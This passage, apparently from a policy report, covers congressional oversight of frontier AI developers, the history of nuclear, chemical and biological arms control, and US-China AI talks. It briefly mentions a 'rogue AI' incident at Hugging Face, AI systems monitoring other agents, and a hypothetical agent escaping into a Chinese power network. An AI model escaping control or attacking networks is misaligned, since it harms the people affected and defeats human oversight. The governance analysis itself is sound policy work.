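House Democratic committee leaders made the most specific request on 29 October, the date Targeted News Service gives from the press release. They asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents, including misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), within 48 hours of detecting them. California allows 15 days for most incidents, and its definition of an incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The House request covers more incidents and sets a shorter deadline, but no law requires companies to comply. From January, a committee chair could subpoena the records of a company that had not reported incidents.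 Subpoenas normally cover only existing documents, so an ongoing duty to report new incidents would still require legislation.

Committee chairs also decide which hearings to hold and which bills get a vote. The chairs of the House Oversight and Judiciary committees need only consult the senior member of the other party before issuing a subpoena, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Witnesses who lie to Congress can go to prison, so a chief executive's testimony is more useful than an interview.

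On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley questioned Chris Painter of METR about the Hugging Face attack. Painter said that agents now work too fast for people to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

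Enforcement is weakest against the administration. If an official ignores a subpoena, the House can vote to hold him in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The House can sue instead, which may take years. In November the White House counsel warned Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the Oversight Committee, that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality". Presidents of both parties have resisted letting their White House advisers testify, and Clayton's force reports to a White House adviser. Congress has more influence over Clayton in his other job, because the Senate confirmed him and the intelligence committees help set his agencies' budgets.

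Congress can also influence AI policy through spending. Lawmakers could give the testing centre more money, or require an agency to report on its AI work before it can spend part of its budget. The president can veto a spending bill, but he needs some of them to keep the government open. Zoe Lofgren, who is due to chair the House Science Committee, accuses agencies of withholding money that Congress told them to spend. She wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

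Not all of this oversight is partisan. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, quote the Republican senator John Curtis asking who in the government had advised Nvidia's board about Huang and what they said. Three Republican House committee chairs said that Huang's return did not settle the national security questions.

### Whether AI should have its own committee

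Several congressional committees could claim jurisdiction over AI, including those for commerce, science, homeland security and the judiciary. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. In November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both houses, but on 1 December he lost the vote for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea.

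House members have started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with co-chairs from both parties. When an AI system fails, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts to find out why and tell Congress. A caucus is a voluntary group and can't issue subpoenas, so it must rely on information people choose to share.

More than 50 advocacy groups are more worried about who gets the existing posts. They want committee chairs who refuse money from the technology industry's political action committees, Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. A new congressional committee could make the problem of industry money worse, because the industry would know whose campaigns to fund.

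### The atomic commission and its committee

Congress has created a dedicated committee to oversee a dangerous technology before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Army handed the wartime bomb programme to the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. The commission owned the country's reactors and the material for its bombs. Ordinary congressional oversight would have been nearly useless because much of the commission's work was secret.

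The Act therefore created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which meant telling its members about plans without waiting for them to ask. Unlike other joint committees, the committee could send bills to both houses, and it later gained control over the commission's yearly spending authority. Its members served for many years and learned enough to argue with the experts.

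The committee used this power mostly to demand more nuclear technology. Its members pushed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and faster construction of power reactors. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the commission both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety.

Two years later, a group of power companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisers wrote that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there safely. The commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep the advisers' letter confidential, but one commissioner told Congress about it. In 1957 Congress made the advisers' reports on reactor applications public. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

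The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, attacked the commission's decision, which reflects fairly well on the committee. But the committee did not object to the commission's basic aim of building reactors. By the early 1970s, public hearings had shown that some of the government's own experts doubted the emergency cooling systems in reactors the commission was licensing. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

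The split did not make the regulator good at its job. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new agency had focused too much on licensing plants and too little on how companies ran them. But the split did remove one bad incentive, which Clayton's force brings back. The agency's commissioners no longer had to explain to Congress why the country was building too few reactors.

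A joint committee on AI would need the old committee's right to be informed promptly, but it should share power over bills with the ordinary committees. If those committees kept the right to call witnesses and write laws, companies and their allies would have to win over several chairs instead of one.

### The president's authority over nuclear weapons

American nuclear weapons show how little protection a clear line of responsibility can give. Only the president can order their use. He can consult advisers but needs nobody's consent, even though launching a land-based missile takes at least two officers. To give the order, he identifies himself to military commanders with a code and chooses an option, and the military sends the order to the crews. Land-based missiles can launch within minutes.

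In August 1945, Harry Truman reserved the decision to use atomic bombs for himself, partly to keep generals from making it. During the Cold War, speed became the main argument for leaving the decision to the president, because Soviet missiles could arrive in about half an hour and destroy American missiles on the ground.

Everyone would know who had ordered a nuclear strike, but Congress and the voters could judge the president only afterwards, when it would make little difference. The main check beforehand is that officers must refuse an illegal order, and they would have a few minutes to decide whether the order was legal. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying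 out unusual orders from Richard Nixon, although he had no legal authority to require this.

Ted Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, has also sponsored bills since 2016 to stop a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress has declared war. The two proposals are compatible because nobody can undo a nuclear strike, whereas a developer can switch a suspended model back on. One official should therefore be able to stop a model quickly, subject to prompt review by a judge, but allowing a dangerous model to run should require more than one person's agreement.

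### Britain, the EU, China and Australia

Britain has expertise in AI but little power over the companies that develop it. Its AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. It tests many frontier models before release, but companies give it access voluntarily. The governing Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but Britain still has no such law. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister also has to attract AI investment. Parliament can question that minister, but she can't order a developer to withdraw a model on the institute's advice.

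The EU has more power and probably less technical depth. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on matters other than frontier models. The Commission can investigate developers and fine them, subject to review by the EU courts. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The office promotes European AI as well, which is another version of the Atomic Energy Commission's mistake of both promoting and regulating an industry. The European Parliament can question the commissioner in charge, but it can't remove her by its own vote without dismissing the entire Commission.

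China divides AI regulation among several ministries, the most important being the Cyberspace Administration. Seven of them jointly issued the country's 2023 rules on generative AI. Developers must assess the security of public chatbots and similar services and register them with the authorities before launch, and 302 services had been registered by the end of 2024. The assessments deal largely with forbidden political content and other harmful output, so they reveal less about whether an agent could escape a test environment. The Cyberspace Administration can act quickly against a company, but it answers to the Communist Party leadership, and no independent legislature or court can force it to explain a decision not to act.

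Australia has the least technical capacity of these governments, but its parliament has learned a lot. Documents on the Medicare breach revealed the government's own failures as well as OpenAI's. A parliamentary inquiry can question ministers and the officials under them, but it has little power over executives in California, and the government can ignore its recommendations.

The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has spent little on checking their models. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the predecessor of the Commerce testing centre. Even on the lower estimate of its revenue, OpenAI would take in that much in just over two hours. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 staff and more than $900 million, mostly from fees, to oversee the country's reactors and other users of nuclear material. Overseeing a handful of AI developers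 doesn't require an agency of that size, but a centre with a few dozen experts could hardly test every new model and also inspect the companies.

### One official or several

The case for a single responsible official is strongest after an accident. If an American model shut down a dozen hospitals tomorrow, Clayton could truthfully say that his force only coordinates, Lutnick that his centre only tests what companies volunteer, Ferguson that the FTC protects consumers, and the Attorney General that no prosecutor had brought him a case. Dennis Thompson's problem of many hands applies to governments at least as much as to companies, and his solution of naming the responsible person beforehand would work here too.

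Dividing authority also has advantages. A president who wants to protect a friendly company has to pressure several agencies instead of one. If one agency misses a danger, another may notice it, or at least be free to criticise the first agency afterwards, as accident investigators were free to criticise the FAA over the 737 MAX.

These advantages come from separating conflicting jobs, which the present American arrangement mostly doesn't do. The four bodies overlap, and Clayton and Ferguson each have to both promote American AI and deal with its dangers. It would be better to make one Senate-confirmed official responsible for the safety of frontier models but not for winning the AI race. A separate board would investigate accidents, including any mistakes the official made, and other departments would continue to promote the industry.

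An official with only that job might be too cautious, since the public would blame her for a disaster but rarely for a useful model that arrived late. Drug regulators face the same criticism. Congress could let the president overrule her if he did so in writing and sent Congress his reasons within a few days. He could still choose speed over safety, but he couldn't leave Clayton or a company to answer for the choice.

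## How states came to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Congress cannot give an American official the power to inspect a laboratory in China. Governments faced the same limit with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they eventually negotiated a treaty on each. The nuclear and chemical treaties rely on international inspectors. The biological weapons treaty has none, and the Soviet Union, which helped to draft it, violated it on an enormous scale.

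### What the atomic scientists asked for

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised the wartime atomic bomb project, met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating international control, because he expected an arms race otherwise. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the meeting mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

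In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's case in writing. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British codename for the project, also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Roosevelt showed the document to none of his advisers, according to OSTI, the U.S. Energy Department's office for scientific information. Because the project was secret, Bohr could not then take his case to a legislature or a newspaper.

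In *The Franck Report* (June 1945), Franck, Hughes and five colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory advised the Secretary of War against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island, then offering to give it up if all nations accepted controls. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb, though this would also rule out nuclear power. Or it could allow unlimited production and keep exact accounts of every pound of uranium mined. The report warned that "no paper agreement" would be enough under either system, because no nation could stake its existence on another's signature.

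President Truman's advisers reconsidered the question that month and still recommended using the bomb. The scientists were about right, though, in expecting other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the uranium to catch up soon. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

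In July 1955, while both superpowers were building hydrogen bombs, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. It urged governments to renounce war and scientists to meet and assess the danger. Governments did not renounce war, but scientists met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in 1957 and founded a lasting organisation, as Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* recounts. Its conferences let Soviet and Western scientists talk privately, and some of them advised their governments on the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Nobody can say how much the conferences contributed, because public fear of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis also pushed governments towards a test ban.

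### The plan to own the dangerous steps

The most ambitious proposal came from inside the American government. In January 1946 the Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked a board of experts chaired by David Lilienthal for a plan. That March, Barnard, Oppenheimer and their colleagues on the board published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

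*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspections alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to work out what the government intended to do with it. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations and do research. Inspectors who found a national enrichment plant wouldn't need to work out its purpose, because its existence would be a violation.

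The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have plants on theirs and some time to respond. The scheme also relied on giving countries "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not be used in a bomb, but making such fuel was not possible.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work, so he changed the plan. He left mining and refining to private companies. He demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto for permanent members of the Security Council. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, while the United States would keep its bombs until the end of the process.

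Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a plan for all countries to destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without their support.

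Some blame Baruch for the plan's failure. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained at the time that the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its science and its ore, and that the plan would make it give up both before the United States gave up anything. Baruch also spent months fighting over the veto, although it would hardly have mattered, because if a great power had started building bombs in secret, the others would have had to decide whether to go to war, with or without a vote.

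Another explanation is that no plan could have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes was probably enough to prevent an agreement. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials were also half-hearted about an agreement because they expected their monopoly to last for years.

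The second explanation is stronger, since Stalin would probably have refused the Acheson-Lilienthal plan too. But historians have far better records of the American side, so they have less evidence for their conclusions about Stalin. Baruch's changes still hurt the proposal by making it look like an attempt to preserve American dominance and giving the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.

### How the nuclear inspectors work

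States ended up with something closer to the Franck committee's bookkeeping. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread civilian nuclear technology and keep it from being used for weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. The agency's historian, Röhrlich, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and secure American leadership in it.

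The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, these members get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, which they have mostly failed to do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

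A member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Each plant keeps accounts, and inspectors visit to compare them with what they can weigh and measure. They calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because measurements are imperfect. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, and the agency assumes that 8 kilograms are enough for a first bomb, so enough material for ten bombs could go missing without the measurements revealing it. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits.

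Each government answers to the agency's 35-nation board for every kilogram of nuclear material, and the board judges compliance from accounts and inspections. If it finds a violation, it can refer the country to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot punish anyone itself, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The consequences depend on the Security Council, where any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto them.

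Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only what a country declares. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year and found the declared fuel accounted for, while Iraq ran a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. The agency discovered the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go almost anywhere. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol, under which countries provide more information and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples. About 140 countries now apply it, but joining is voluntary.

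The inspectors were also right about Iraq. In March 2003 they told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no evidence of one either.

In North Korea, inspectors caught the violation early but could not stop it. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's samples showed that it had done so several times, and satellite pictures suggested that there were two hidden waste sites. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the sites. The board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to cooperate. A deal with the United States froze plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the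 inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

In 2002 an opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran, and inspectors then found violations. UN sanctions helped to produce a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then gradually stopped complying. American and Israeli aircraft bombed its enrichment plants in 2025.

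The treaty has still done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. American security guarantees probably explain part of the difference, because they reduced the need for a bomb among allies such as Japan and West Germany, which could have built one.

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's arsenals under separate treaties. START I, which took effect in 1994, allowed each side to inspect at short notice and to station inspectors permanently outside certain missile factories. Its successor, New START, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, and Russia had stopped allowing inspections well before then.

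Recent arms control offers few examples of independent verification to build on. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to mutual trust and a shared sense of vulnerability. The vulnerability seems more important, since governments that trusted each other would probably not have paid to station inspectors outside missile factories.

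### Chemical weapons with inspectors, biological weapons without

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let countries keep making them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned making or possessing them.

The chemical convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. The inspectors also make routine visits to private chemical plants, because many ingredients of weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both printing ink and mustard gas. Companies can cover unrelated equipment and documents during a visit to protect trade secrets. The main American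 chemical industry association supported the convention.

Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Governments worried about damaging relations, provoking a challenge in return, or being wrong in public.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a month after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It had not declared everything, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had carried out further chemical attacks. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia had already used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria and to end the mandate of an earlier team of investigators.

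The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When governments negotiated it, the United States had already renounced biological weapons because it saw little military use for them, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. A member that suspects another of violating the convention can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign inspectors had no right to check. The West learned the scale of the programme from defectors, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik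 in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992.

Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' secrets. It also argued that inspections would not catch cheats, since a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample and then sterilise the equipment. That is a good reason not to expect too much from inspectors. But the Soviet programme included enormous factories, and inspectors with the right to visit Sverdlovsk would have made it much harder for the Soviet government to maintain that tainted meat caused the anthrax outbreak there.

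### How biologists regulated themselves

Biologists acted faster on genetic engineering, and without a treaty. In 1972 the American biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from different organisms in a test tube. Other scientists worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. In July 1974 Berg and ten others asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they complied.

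About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk. Low-risk experiments needed ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants advised against the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines for laboratories that received its money. The NIH relaxed them as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safe.

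The scientists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 gave up relatively little. Their field was small, nobody was yet selling a product, and the NIH could withdraw a laboratory's grants. Frontier AI developers have paused work too, but they have billions of dollars at stake and no funder that could make a pause binding. The organisers at Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda, and Soviet weapons scientists were soon using the new techniques.

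The table counts the years until a binding limit on possessing the weapons or doing the experiments.

| Case | From first demonstration to binding rule | What is monitored | Who inspects | Known violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years: first test in 1945, treaty in force in 1970 | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them | IAEA | Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya |
| Chemical weapons | 82 years: gas attack at Ypres in 1915, convention in force in 1997 | Stockpiles and plants that handle listed chemicals | OPCW | Syria |
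| Biological weapons | 35 years: Japan's plague attacks in China in 1940, convention in force in 1975 | Nothing, apart from members' own reports | Nobody | Soviet Union |
| Genetic engineering | 4 years: first combined DNA in 1972, U.S. guidelines in 1976 | Experiments at laboratories with NIH money | Mainly the institutions' own safety committees | An unapproved experiment on two patients in 1980, which cost the researcher grants |

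### Whether AI resembles nuclear technology

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have both cited the IAEA as a model for AI. *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) rejected the idea soon after Altman raised it, and scholars have argued about it since. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of the works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress the model's limits.

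The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI is in the materials they require. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium, while AI developers need advanced chips, which smugglers already move across borders and China may learn to make for itself.

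Defenders of the comparison reply that chips are at least physical objects and that very few companies can make the best ones. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues, in Hatz's summary, that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level they have handled before if they focus on hardware and develop the methods in time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for enforceable rules on AI.

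This is plausible for training the largest models. But a bomb still takes several kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1945, while AI developers need less and less computing power to reach the same performance. A limit on chips would therefore have to keep falling, and it would not help much once someone had published or stolen a model's weights.

The difference in ownership matters less. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build frontier AI models. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe expected those companies to keep building them whatever governments did. Since then, one letter from the U.S. Commerce Department has taken Claude Fable 5 offline within hours. A treaty can also reach private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to pass laws that bind its own firms, and the state answers to the other members if inspectors find a violation.

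People could see what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. That makes agreement on AI controls harder, though Röhrlich warns against assuming that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. The first plan failed within 17 months, and the agency took over a decade to create. States also banned biological weapons without any comparable disaster. A bigger practical problem is that a company or government can train a dangerous model without producing anything as easy to detect as a nuclear explosion. American aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive dust.

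AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn note, while businesses of almost every kind use AI. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons. Chemistry has many civilian uses too, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose. Inspectors can usually tell an ink factory from a mustard gas plant by its equipment and the quantities of chemicals it stores, but they would struggle to tell from a model's weights whether its owner meant to use it to defend hospitals or attack them.

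Countries may also find it harder to stop competing over AI than over nuclear weapons. Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little to its security. The superpowers still built tens of thousands of unnecessary warheads, but they eventually found it safe to cut their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which a better AI model would stop being useful to a government.

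Researchers can learn from differences as well as similarities, as Hatz argues in defending the comparison, but that reasoning would justify comparing AI with almost anything. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) gives a more useful test. Nuclear-style institutions may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes great resources to build and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor, while rules like those for genetic engineering may suit AI that is dangerous but widely accessible. Today's largest models fit the nuclear description until someone releases the weights and smaller computers can run them.

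### The lessons that survive the differences

Iraq showed that inspectors need the right to visit undeclared sites. The chemical convention shows that they also need to use that right, which is easier if an international body can order an inspection without waiting for one government to accuse another. An AI agreement that covered only registered data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq, where inspectors counted fuel at Tuwaitha while secret work went on nearby.

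The order of concessions matters as much as the final goal. Amodei's plan to slow down while keeping the American lead in AI could sound to Chinese officials like Baruch's offer, in which the Soviet Union would have revealed its secrets while the United States kept its bombs. Chinese officials would be more likely to accept steps that both countries take at the same time and can verify.

Negotiators also have to agree on penalties in advance. North Korea and Syria faced weaker penalties than they might have because each was protected by a permanent member of the Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so neither could expect the Council to punish the other. Each would need some other response, such as the right to resume its own AI work as soon as inspectors report a violation or lose access.

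The technical work can start before governments are ready to agree. The Acheson-Lilienthal board wrote its plan in about two months and got the science of denatured fuel wrong. The Franck committee proposed accounting for uranium in 1945, but governments did not apply such accounting worldwide until the 1970s, and inspectors were still correcting its weaknesses in the 1990s. Researchers who want a treaty on AI could already test ways of counting chips and checking training runs with companies and governments that volunteer.

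## Agreements between states on AI

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how large a model anyone may train, and none lets foreign inspectors into a data centre. Governments have signed declarations, set up UN bodies to study and discuss AI, and written one treaty, which deals more with human rights than with catastrophes. The United States and China, whose companies would matter most to any limit, began regular talks only in September.

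### Declarations, a convention and two UN bodies

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations, but it was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. None of these texts is binding, and the later ones had more signatories but dealt less with catastrophic risk.

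The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU have signed it. The treaty binds a country only after that country ratifies it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. Countries that ratify it must assess the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a ban. They can decide how to apply this to private companies and can leave out national security. They report to one another on what they have done, but the convention creates no inspectors or fines.

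In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence on AI but may not prescribe policy. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States voted against. The Dialogue is open to all UN member states, which the early AI summits were not. Neither body can bind a government, and both exclude military AI.

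### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round. They resumed the talks in September 2026 during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

Days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, a further meeting in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House wrote "super intelligence" and Beijing wrote "AI".

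If an escaped American agent got into a Chinese power company's network, for example, the channel could help Beijing find out quickly whether this was an attack. But the announcements don't define an incident or name the officials at each end, as the investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The official in Washington could also pass on only what he knew. OpenAI may have been unaware of the Medicare breach for weeks, and no federal law would have made it tell the government once it found out. A hotline between governments therefore depends on each country's own monitoring and reporting laws.

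Bessent said on 10 November that the Americans expected to compare pre-release testing methods for AI models with the Chinese. Trump and Xi discussed AI, among other things, in an hour-long meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials from the two countries were due to hold their own talks on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but public reports do not show whether those talks took place.

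The two sides described the leaders' meeting differently. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent went further, telling CNBC the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question raised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower and clearer agreement that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

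On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or use. The announcement is still a change, since he had rejected any international scheme to govern AI two months earlier. But so far the only results are a plan to talk and a channel with unpublished rules, and neither binds either government.

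The dialogue is also vulnerable to the trade dispute because it grew out of the trade talks, and a breakdown in one could easily end the other. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the U.S. Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, although the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

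A modest next step would be for China and the United States to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, as Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. China already requires security assessments of public chatbots, and the United States has a voluntary review of systems' hacking ability. Officials could compare the two without either country giving up chips or secrets.

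### Four designs for something stronger

An inspection agency is the most familiar design. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues describe a body that would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and possibly check that they comply. Such an agency needs a rule that inspectors can check. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but inspectors looking for "unsafe AI" would have no comparable quantity to measure.

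*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license its own developers, and the body would check whether the country's regulator met minimum standards. Members would refuse products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

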